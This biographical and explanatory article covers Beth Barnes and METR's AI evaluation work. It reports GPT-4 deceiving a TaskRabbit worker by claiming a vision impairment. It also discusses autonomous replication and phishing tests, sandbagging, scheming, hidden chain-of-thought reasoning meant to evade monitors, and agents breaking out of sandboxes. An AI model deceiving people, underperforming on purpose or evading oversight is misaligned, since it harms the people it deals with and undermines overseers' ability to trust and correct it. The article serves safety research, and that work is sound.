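# Beth Barnes and the staff of METR

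## From OpenAI's alignment team to leading METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California. It studies the most advanced AI systems to find out, as METR puts it, whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Beth Barnes founded METR and is its chief executive. She came from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, where she worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them.

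METR mostly tests frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The ones discussed here are language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. When it has tools, such as a web browser and a command line, and can keep working until a job is finished, it becomes an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks on a computer by itself.

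An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or of how it tends to behave. Many tests in machine learning consist of whatever questions were easy to collect and grade. Barnes told Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a podcast episode from July 2024, that her team works backwards from a threat model, a specific account of how an AI system could cause serious harm and which abilities that would take. For example, a model that escaped from its developer and kept itself running elsewhere would need computers and money to pay for them, and it might have to deal with criminals willing to rent out servers against a government's wishes. Evaluators turn each of these activities into a task that they can run repeatedly on a test machine. The tasks always leave out part of the threat. Evaluators can't have a model commit real crimes, and a realistic task might take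 weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars to run, so they build shorter, cheaper ones and try to keep track of how much these differ from the original threat.

### Debate and the arguments nobody could check

Before OpenAI, Barnes was a research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, the work concerned scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. Researchers use them to forecast how fast AI will improve. At OpenAI she helped develop safety targets and tested methods of "scalable oversight", ways for people to supervise AI systems on work too hard to check directly.

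In her public work, Barnes spent more effort on debate than on any other method. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue. The two take turns making short statements about a question, a human judge decides which gave the more true and useful information, and the winner gets the reward. In one of Barnes's examples, the question is where to go on holiday. One AI names a place, and the other objects that the traveller's passport won't be ready in time. The first replies that an expedited passport would still cost less than the flight to the rival destination. The judge follows only this line of argument and never sees the thousands of other considerations behind each proposal. The judge has reason to trust those because the opponent knows as much as the speaker and has an incentive to attack the weakest point. If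 the step the opponent attacks turns out to be sound, the rest are probably sound too.

Barnes tried this out with people in place of the AIs. In an earlier interview, she told Filan (2021) that people who knew physics debated physics problems in front of judges who knew very little. The judges came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The debaters all tried to win, even those defending wrong answers. Free-form debates went badly because a dishonest debater could dodge a criticism or pretend it referred to something else. In a question about icebergs melting in water, one debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument, and the ice plus the air bubble inside it in another. Each use looked reasonable on its own.

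Changes to the rules dealt with many of these tricks. Debaters who wanted to choose which point to pursue had to pay a little of their score for the privilege. An honest debater could expect to reach a real flaw and win the payment back, while a dishonest one would go on paying for nothing. Against ambiguity the group devised "cross-examination". The system saves a copy of each debater at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. Since the copy has no idea how the debate went on, it can't pick the convenient meaning. (Barnes said the idea was mostly not hers.)

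In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a trick that no change of rules had stopped, which they called the problem of "obfuscated arguments". Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step is false. A judge who checks one random step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. For an even chance, the judge would have to check 500 steps, which saves little over reading the whole argument. Now suppose that all 1,000 steps are true, and a dishonest opponent insists that there is a mistake. The judge sees almost the same thing in both cases: a long argument, an objection that nobody can pin down, and a checked step that turns out to be fine.

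The honest debater can't find the flaw because the dishonest one doesn't know where it is either. In the strategy Barnes and Christiano described, the dishonest debater picks a sensible-sounding claim that is related to the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts it, argues that it supports the answer, then defends it in the same way with further claims. After many rounds, several of the claims are probably false, though the debater didn't deliberately choose false ones.

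Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above X. One of those statements is false, but identifying which one would amount to factoring the number, which is famously hard. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. They worried more about physics, where they thought they could construct such arguments for every question they had studied and saw no way to tell them from honest ones.

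Irving and others had raised the general difficulty years earlier, and the new observation was that people could exploit it in ordinary language. Barnes told Filan that the group had not shown this robustly by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and become pessimistic. Still, they concluded that debate might extend what a person can check only to arguments short enough, or tolerant enough of errors, for random checking to work. And much of what a model knows may never have come from step-by-step reasoning. It may be a rule of thumb that worked on the training data, which a debater can hardly prove to a judge without going back through the data. By April 2021 Barnes had stopped working on debate, though other researchers have kept looking for rules that get around the problem.

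### Leaving OpenAI

Barnes's other work at OpenAI was closer to what METR does. Before the company released code models, which write computer programs, she checked them for misalignment, meaning signs that a model was doing something other than what its developers and users wanted. Unlike the debate research, which concerned a way of training future systems, these checks tested particular models that were about to be released, and they are evaluations in the sense METR uses.

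She left OpenAI in 2022. Two years later, she told TIME that she had wanted to be "an independent voice", able to talk to policymakers and other AI companies without her employer's communications staff having strong opinions about it. She explained the case for evaluation to the magazine Asterisk (Barnes, in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, June 2023), saying that AI systems will at some point be potentially very dangerous, and that someone should check whether such systems are safe before anyone builds them or connects them to the internet.

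Evaluation was also more tractable for a technical reason, though this is an inference from the two bodies of work and Barnes doesn't give it as her motive. Debate aimed to extract everything a model knows, so that a model planning to deceive people would have to reveal the plan. A capability test can ignore the model's intentions. If a model can't do serious harm even when evaluators try hard to make it do so, then for the time being nobody needs to know whether it would want to.

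### ARC Evals and the tests of GPT-4 and Claude

Barnes set up her project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit run by Paul Christiano, who had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI. The project was called ARC Evals, and METR's *Paul Christiano* describes it as a project that ARC incubated. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, agreed to let ARC Evals test their systems as a third party.

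In *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations*, Barnes explained to a general audience that ARC was testing whether a model could gain resources and evade human oversight on its own. She told Asterisk that the threshold was autonomous replication, meaning that the model could plausibly copy itself to another server and make the money to pay for it if no human tried to stop it. That assumption was deliberately generous to the model. A typical task was to take a credit card and set up a server running a copy of itself. The staff described the task and the available tools, let the model work, and watched how it failed.

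The staff then helped GPT-4 with the tasks. It had no good way to use the internet, but other people were clearly going to build one, so a staff member acted as the browser, describing pages and clicking buttons at the model's command. Sometimes the staff had the model produce several possible next steps and picked the best. They also sometimes corrected it when it referred to text that wasn't there, a mistake they expected further training to remove. This help was part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. A failure is stronger evidence of a model's limits if the model had help with every problem that someone might soon fix.

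ARC would have preferred to do much of this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the behaviour the testers want, but OpenAI did not give it that access. ARC tested only early versions of GPT-4, not the final version released to the public, which could take in longer texts and was better at solving problems.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources by itself. According to Barnes, when the staff patched one weakness, the model failed because of another. Asked to run a phishing campaign, in which a scammer tricks someone into handing over a password, GPT-4 could explain every stage but wrote as if it were warning potential victims, and it tried to send the email before it had built the fake website. But it quickly understood a confusing arrangement of servers and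 programs that Barnes later had trouble explaining to people.

The part that became famous was an exchange with a worker from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. GPT-4 needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was, and it told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Barnes told Filan in 2024 that the team had been "messing around" and had not thought the episode significant. The team had also given the model a hint that the worker might be useful. The episode shows GPT-4 deceiving a person during a task, but it is poor evidence of what the model could have done unaided.

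The larger weakness was in the reassuring result. Barnes said in the same interview that, without fine-tuning, a test can give a wildly wrong result for a mundane reason, such as prompts in a format the model hasn't seen in training. ARC had to assume that OpenAI had trained the model sensibly and that there was no easy way to improve it. Some later evidence supports that assumption. Before GPT-4's release, the team had forecast how quickly the public would get more out of the model than they had, and the surprises were at the low end of what they expected. But on the day of release, the tests supported little more than a "probably not" about some early versions of the model.

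A fuller report later in 2023 covered four agents, built from GPT-4 and Claude, on twelve tasks that ranged from finding information in a computer's files to carrying out a phishing attack from start to finish. Such work has its own risks. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* acknowledged that a description of its tests had inspired Auto-GPT's creator to write the program, which is widely used for turning language models into agents. Barnes told Asterisk that ARC Evals was forming a safety oversight board, to which staff would have to justify experiments before running them.

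### Independence, a new name and changes at the top

On 19 September 2023, ARC Evals announced that it would leave ARC and become a standalone nonprofit. A week later it published its outline of responsible scaling policies, under which a company commits to adding specified safeguards when its models reach specified capability levels. It took the name METR on 4 December, according to METR's *Updates*.

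Barnes has been chief executive for only part of METR's existence. She held the title in March 2024, when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* appeared. The following month she became head of research, and Emma Abele, until then METR's president, became executive director. Abele's background was in fluid mechanics. According to METR's biography of her from that period, *Emma Abele*, she joined as chief of staff in March 2023, and her work included growing and managing the team and setting its direction with Barnes.

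The arrangement lasted about a year at most. Abele has been on leave since February 2025, and Barnes was chief executive again by 2 June 2025, when 80,000 Hours published *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*. METR announced the 2024 change in its updates but not the change back. Abele's leave is the obvious explanation for Barnes's return, but the only evidence for it is the timing.

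Chris Painter is now METR's president and Hjalmar Wijk is its chief scientist, the titles METR's biographies gave them in August 2026. Painter gave written testimony to the US Senate under that title on 30 September 2026. METR's *Chris Painter* mentions an earlier fellowship at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. According to METR's *Hjalmar Wijk*, Wijk left a doctorate in computer science at Oxford to join METR and works on threat models.

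Abele remains involved in METR as an adviser and board member, according to the June 2026 version of METR's *Emma Abele*. METR began inside Christiano's organisation. He also used to sit on METR's board and advise it on technical matters, but he is no longer affiliated with it.

Barnes also appears on the website of LawZero, a Montreal organisation that is building AI systems with safety as the first priority. LawZero's *Team* lists her under her METR title, among researchers from other institutions, and its page *Beth Barnes* mentions no post at LawZero. She was not among the seven people LawZero (2026) appointed to its board and advisory council in January.

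## The researchers and what they measured

The 2023 tests of GPT-4 could not show how much closer the next model had come to replicating by itself. Neither could the fuller report from that year, because its four agents managed only the easiest of the twelve tasks. Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the report, had been a doctoral student at Berkeley and, according to METR's *Lawrence Chan*, had worked at the safety organisation Redwood Research, partly on the inner workings of neural networks.

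Before joining METR, David Rein led the work at New York University on a different kind of test, GPQA (2023), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search wouldn't be enough to answer them. Other specialists in the same field got about 65% right, while skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even with the internet and more than half an hour per question. GPT-4 scored 39%. By the end of 2025 the leading models were scoring around 90% or higher on the 198 most carefully filtered questions. GPQA no longer distinguishes between the best models, because a one-point lead on that set is only two questions and some of the remaining errors may be due to faulty questions.

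Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, worked on AI risk at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre on Long-Term Risk before turning to threat models, according to METR. The ability to do AI research could prove dangerous, because if models can do the work of a company's research engineers, its next models might improve faster than anyone can prepare for them. In 2024 Wijk and colleagues built RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering problems such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip, and gave them to AI agents and 61 human experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents tried out ideas much faster than the experts but gained less from extra time.

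### The time horizon

RE-Bench compared people and agents at a few fixed time limits, on problems that were all about equally long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measured a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, which gave a scale that could cover much weaker and much stronger models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for the tasks on which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

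Thomas Kwa studied computer science at Caltech and worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organisation, according to METR's *Thomas Kwa*. Ben West founded two companies, Health eFilings and Statistok, and designed an analytics platform for healthcare organisations, according to METR's *Ben West*.

The 170 tasks all involved software or research skills. The shortest, picking out the one shell script from a list of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Most of the longer tasks outside RE-Bench came from HCAST, a collection that Rein led. Kwa and colleagues added 66 tasks of 30 seconds or less, because the models of 2019 would have failed everything else.

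To find out how long the tasks take, METR paid software engineers and specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity to do them. They had about five years of experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to a very slow attempt. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and used researchers' estimates.

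The models then tried the same tasks, about eight times each, with tools for working on a computer. A program scored every attempt, and the researchers converted each score to a success or a failure. For tasks with a range of possible scores, they set the pass mark at the level of human performance.

For each model, they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

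p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, p is the model's chance of success, t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half, so the model's predicted chance of success at its time horizon is 50%.

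With natural logarithms, the formula also means that the odds of success are (h/t) to the power β. A model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 1 has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, on a 15-minute task, and 1 to 4, or 20%, on a four-hour task. The fourfold gap between 15 minutes and one hour is close to what Kwa and colleagues found for real models, which succeeded 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than those on which they succeeded half the time.

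A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may still always succeed at some tasks of that length and always fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also isn't the time a model spends working, since agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

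In the 2025 results, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The results also showed signs of a faster pace from 2024. Going from one hour to eight hours takes three doublings, which is 21 months if each takes seven months and 12 months if each takes four.

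Kwa and colleagues were more confident in this rate than in any one model's horizon. If the tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth from one model to the next stays about the same. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026) supports their view. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed much more, rising by 28 to 47% when people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, were counted. The doubling time could still be wrong, because METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and growth look slower. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

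The meaning of an "hour" causes more misunderstanding. METR's contractors were new to each task. When they attempted fixes from METR's own software projects, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' success rates matched the contractors' times rather than the maintainers'. So a one-hour horizon is closer to an hour of work by a new hire than by an experienced employee.

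The tasks were also tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones for "messiness", using 16 features such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half and argues that this should have been the headline result. This is a fair objection to treating the horizon as a measure of real work, but a weaker one to the trend, because performance on the messier tasks was improving at a similar rate.

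### The November 2026 update

Within a year the best models had nearly outgrown the tasks, even though METR had expanded the collection. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, when she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she already thought that guess was much too conservative, but she warned against taking the 12 hours literally. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had only guesses of how long people would need. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are also too few failures to show where its success curve crosses 50%.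 In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), including Barnes, also wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The horizon was still growing exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from o3's 110 minutes to a 40-hour week takes between four and five doublings. At the seven-month rate, there would have been fewer than three in the 19 months between o3 and the update. The tasks have changed, so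 the comparison is rough, but the growth fits a doubling time of about four months much better than one of seven.

METR also tested models on tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

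The accounts of the first task are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. On either account, the models are improving but are not well above the minimum that METR's researchers would accept.

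One likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and less well for choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. The original time-horizon tasks also needed automatic checking, so METR was mostly measuring the kind of work that training improves most. METR's mid-year *Progress Report* (2026) found a similar split. Agents could complete software projects of days or weeks where progress was easy to check, including re-creating complex programs without seeing the original code. They were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of an opponent.

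This matters for the threat model behind RE-Bench, because automating AI research would require judgment as well as engineering. The new tasks begin to measure judgment, but they can't yet support a trend line like the one for software. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that, at an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Other people had produced those estimates by using a general index of AI capability to extend METR's results. The multiples are a serious problem for such forecasts but weaker evidence against METR's own measurements,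 because METR never claimed that they described all the work inside an AI company.

### Developers with and without AI

Joel Becker and Nate Rush measured whether AI makes people faster at their own jobs, which no set of benchmark tasks can show. Becker's background is in academic economics, according to METR's *Joel Becker*. Fortune described both as members of METR's technical staff when it reported their results.

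Their trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on their own projects, and a random draw determined whether they could use AI for each one. Without the draw, they might have used AI mainly on easy tasks, or only when they were stuck, which would have skewed the comparison. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor Pro.

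Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing the work they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

The result applies to those tools and to people who knew their projects very well. METR's maintainers had been 5 to 18 times faster than contractors on the same code, so an agent that works like a capable newcomer may have little to offer someone who already knows the code. But the gap between what developers believed and what the study measured matters well beyond this group, because many claims about AI and productivity rest on asking people how much faster they feel.

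METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change. In February 2026, METR (2026) judged the data unreliable, mainly because too many people no longer wanted to work without AI.

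Some developers refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial was therefore missing much of the work on which AI helped most, and the measured speedup was probably too low. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour also made recruitment harder. The time measurements had become less reliable too, because a developer could set an agent to work and do something else while it ran. From conversations with the participants, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but the trial gave only very weak evidence of how much.

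A survey can reach people who would never agree to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, how much difference AI made to their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast. On three questions about how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some low-priority tasks very quick. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of data that would once have taken days, without improving the project much.

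The survey can't establish that any of these gains are real. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many other respondents came through the staff's own networks. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times in value for March 2025, when Becker and Rush's developers felt faster but were working more slowly. The two results don't contradict each other, because the groups and questions were different, but the similar perception of a gain is a reason for caution. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leaned towards thinking that they had lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, though it also considered that they might have lowered them too far.

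Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### Departures

Several of the people behind these results have since left METR or appear to have. By July 2026, METR listed West as former staff. Its biographies still described Becker as technical staff in April and Kwa and Chan in June, but METR's list of 24 November 2026 did not include those three or Rush among the technical staff. Absence from the list is weak evidence of departure on its own, since the list also leaves out Brian Goodrich and Nikola Jurkovic, who had helped write the update four days earlier.

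Other profiles also suggest that three of them have left METR. Kwa's own profile lists OpenAI as an employer, and Chan's lists Cal OES, California's emergency services office. A conference profile describes Becker as head of Qally's and formerly of METR. Rein was still on METR's November list.

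## What Barnes argues evaluations can and cannot show

METR's numbers describe what models did on particular tasks. Barnes has discussed how much they reveal about safety mostly in interviews, speaking for herself. She talked to Filan in July 2024 and to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in February 2025, in an interview published that June. In 2026 she and Rein appeared on Tim Scarfe's podcast, Machine Learning Street Talk. The speaker labels in The Transcript Desk's edited version, *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, sometimes switch mid-thought, so a few remarks could belong to either guest.

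### Ability and intentions

The 2023 tests of GPT-4 measured only what the model could do. Barnes told Filan in 2024 that this was still enough, because the models of the time couldn't do much harm even if they tried. Intentions are harder to test, since a model with aims of its own may have good reason to behave well while people are watching.

She expected this argument to fail in stages. Once models can do serious harm if nobody stops them, assessors can test the safeguards in what researchers call a control evaluation, for instance by checking whether a model that tried to get past the company's monitoring would succeed. Barnes regards an ordinary capability test as a control evaluation with no safeguards. She expected control to fail eventually too, either because people can't tell whether an action was harmful even after studying it at length, or because models do far more work than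 anyone can check. The company then has to show that its model won't try to do harm.

Capability tests are also limited by the time and money testers spend getting the best performance out of a model. A model that could do AI research, or had escaped and gathered billions of dollars, could spend far more on improving itself. An earlier test showing that it couldn't design a bioweapon would then mean little. For Barnes, this was a reason to concentrate on AI research and autonomous replication. By February 2025 METR was starting work on alignment and control, and she told 80,000 Hours that it would not be possible for much longer to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities.

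Barnes suggested several ways to test alignment. Researchers could deliberately train a model to deceive, put it through a company's normal training and see whether the deception survived. They could also measure how much encouragement a model needs before it cheats, or how much it knows about its own training. Filan objected that a scheming model could fake its results on these tests. Barnes replied that it would have to know exactly when to look aligned and when to reveal an ability, and that a model nobody could train to misbehave would itself look suspicious. She was more worried that people could mistake warning signs for ordinary faults in training. A company might then train the model to stop showing the signs and carry on.

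By 2026 Barnes was putting more weight on a problem that better tests may not solve. A model that is nice and a model that acts nice to gain power later can behave identically. The difference would appear only when the second model had a real chance of taking power, and nobody has put a model in that position. Scarfe suggested that people who use words like "scheming" read too much into systems that may only be following a prompt or imitating science fiction. Barnes answered that developers want agents that can work alone for long periods, and that training for this favours goal-directed behaviour. Scarfe's objection affects how to describe the models more than how dangerous they are, because a model that imitated a schemer to the end would do the same damage as a real one.

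METR has begun to collect cases of misbehaviour. Its June 2026 report plots incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly exceeded what the user had authorised, for example by breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off part of a computer). Such cases can show that a model misbehaves, but finding none doesn't rule out hidden aims.

### Low scores and the safety margin

A low score may only mean that the testers did a poor job. Barnes gave Wiblin the example of KernelBench, a set of tasks in speeding up the low-level code that runs on AI chips. On the public leaderboard, models were making the code only 1% to 5% faster. After one METR researcher spent four weeks on an extended version, models could double the code's speed. Doing so cost about $30, and she thought paying a person to do the same work would cost hundreds of dollars.

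Testers can also make the opposite mistake and do part of the model's thinking for it. To avoid this, Barnes recommended working out the prompts and tools on one set of tasks, then scoring the model on another. Ideally, the two sets should differ as much as the tests differ from the real world.

METR also looked for firmer evidence that a model lacks an ability by collecting the hard decisions in a task, such as whether a strategy is still worth pursuing, and training the model on the right answers. If the model still couldn't learn to choose well, it probably lacked the ability. But with a reasonably large set of examples, models usually learned to do about as well as people. Barnes told Filan that there was no good evidence of upper bounds on what models could do, and METR moved on to other work.

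A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In July 2024 Barnes thought it implausible that the public models were doing this as part of a plan. To leave no written trace, a model would have to plan within a single pass through its network, the computation that produces one token (a word or part of a word), and plan far better there than it could when reasoning at length in writing.

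Barnes expected sandbagging to become more plausible later, and described how to expose it by training the model directly on examples of the task done well. This should work better than reinforcement learning, because the model would need a much more elaborate trick to resist it. With reinforcement learning, a model can keep an ability hidden by never trying, because there are then no successes to reward. For a task that no person can do, though, there may be no examples to train on.

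Because of these doubts, Barnes wants a safety margin, which she calls a buffer. A test should give warning before a model becomes dangerous, early enough to allow for the possibility that the next model will be larger or that people will find ways to get more out of the current one. One way to build in this margin is to make the test easier by giving hints, breaking the task into steps or allowing an absurd amount of computing power. The margin is the gap between when a model can pass with this help and when it could do the real task alone.

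She illustrated a related margin with a ten-point scale of ability. In her example, a model needs to be at level 5 to do a great deal of useful safety research, and at level 6 to carry out an elaborate plot. If monitoring and other restrictions reduce what a model can do by two levels, the plot won't work until the model reaches level 8. That leaves three levels at which the model could do useful work while the restrictions still prevented the plot.

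The numbers are invented, and the idea's main weakness is that real ones would need a good scale. A three-point margin means little unless a point represents the same amount of ability at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Barnes said the lack of a good scale was the biggest bottleneck. One candidate she mentioned was the time a task takes a person, which became the basis of METR's time horizon. That made progress easier to extrapolate, but it doesn't show which horizon would be dangerous. A model's ability could also jump suddenly between two tests and cross the whole margin.

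### Reading the model's reasoning

Barnes's confidence about sandbagging in 2024 depended on models doing their serious thinking in writing. By the time she spoke to Wiblin, OpenAI had released o1, which produces a long chain of thought before it answers but doesn't show it to outsiders. With 20,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, a model could recognise one of METR's tests, decide that OpenAI wouldn't want a high score and do a mediocre job. Barnes thought this unlikely, but an assessor couldn't tell from the test result whether it had happened and would have only a prior belief that it hadn't.

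Barnes had looked at about ten of the reasoning samples OpenAI had published. She found odd shorthand, ungrammatical half-sentences and places where the text seemed to contradict itself. She could still tell roughly what the reasoning was about, and she judged that the language hadn't drifted far enough from English to hide long reasoning about gaming a test, though she thought it was moving in that direction. Ten samples are enough to show that some drift had occurred, but they are weak evidence about everything else the model wrote.

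Barnes expected two kinds of training to make the problem worse. If developers reward only the right answer, nothing keeps the model's reasoning in ordinary English. Some researchers were already trying to replace the words in that reasoning with lists of numbers. If developers penalise reasoning that looks suspicious, the model may learn to write something innocent while working towards the same end. She said it would be great to have enforced rules against both.

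She also made a more modest proposal, in which METR would build a program to search for scheming or unintelligible passages and the company would run it on the hidden reasoning. The company could then publish the numbers and a few reworded examples without revealing the full text. It would also have to declare that it hadn't trained the model to conceal such thoughts. Barnes said this would catch blatant scheming, but she didn't expect it to catch a model clever enough to plan around the check.

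Scarfe raised a more basic doubt in 2026, suggesting that the chain of thought may work like a press secretary, explaining decisions made elsewhere. The Transcript Desk divides the reply between Rein and Barnes. They said METR thinks less about whether the text describes the model's computation exactly than about whether a model could do something harmful without any sign of it in the text. A model could do so on easy tasks, but on sufficiently hard ones, as far as they could tell, it still had to reason in recognisable language and might be unable to stop itself "blurting out" what it was doing. Reading the reasoning is therefore useful only against harm too complicated for a model to work out silently, and models may become able to do more in a single pass.

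### Testing before training

ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 shortly before its release. Barnes told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the period just before release was the wrong one to focus on. As soon as a model exists, someone can steal it, employees can misuse it, and it could act against the company from the company's own servers. By then the developer has spent a lot of money (Wiblin suggested about $100 million), and its staff want to use the result. Barnes compared this with the end of the Second World War, when an American official worried about what to tell Congress if the country didn't use the atomic bomb it had paid for.

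Releasing a model is usually easier to undo, because the company can withdraw it unless it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Release also lets outsiders discover what the model can do. Barnes therefore suggested, as "a bit of a hot take", that tests that delay release could do harm if the company meanwhile builds a stronger model that nobody outside knows about.

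Barnes would rather companies decide before a large training run. They would test their best existing model, estimate how close it was to a dangerous threshold and check which safeguards would be ready in time. They could also train in stages. In Wiblin's example, a company planning to use ten times as much computing power would first use three times as much, which is about halfway on a logarithmic scale, and then stop to test. Barnes thought companies might accept this because they also learn from medium-sized runs how to train more efficiently. The tests should cover the model before the company adds safeguards, and account for any cheap improvements a thief could make.

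This approach depends on forecasting what the next model will be able to do. Barnes had told Filan in 2024 that nobody knew how a model's error in predicting web text, the standard measure of training progress, related to risk. Testing halfway reduces the guesswork but doesn't remove it. The work would also take the company's time, though she thought a few percent of the effort spent on improving the model would be enough.

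METR has tried a different schedule. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's report of the same name, METR assessed whole companies, including their most capable internal models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. These assessments don't have to wait for a launch, but a company could still begin a large training run between them.

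### Responsible scaling policies

These tests have little effect unless someone acts on the results. Responsible scaling policies were meant to settle in advance what a company would do. If a model was about to reach one of the levels named in the policy and the promised safeguards weren't ready, the company would stop. Supporters call such promises if-then commitments.

Barnes told Filan that she, Christiano and Wijk had been working on the idea since about late 2022. They first considered asking companies for a safety case, a reasoned argument that a model is safe, with some form of review. They then tried to write one standard for everyone, but it would have been either full of exceptions or much too strict. Google, for example, already had teams and isolated machines for protecting Gmail data, while OpenAI would have found that level of security much harder to reach. So they left each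 company to set its own limits and hoped that general pressure would tighten them. In his talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter also credits the first formulation, in early 2023, to METR and advisers including Christiano.

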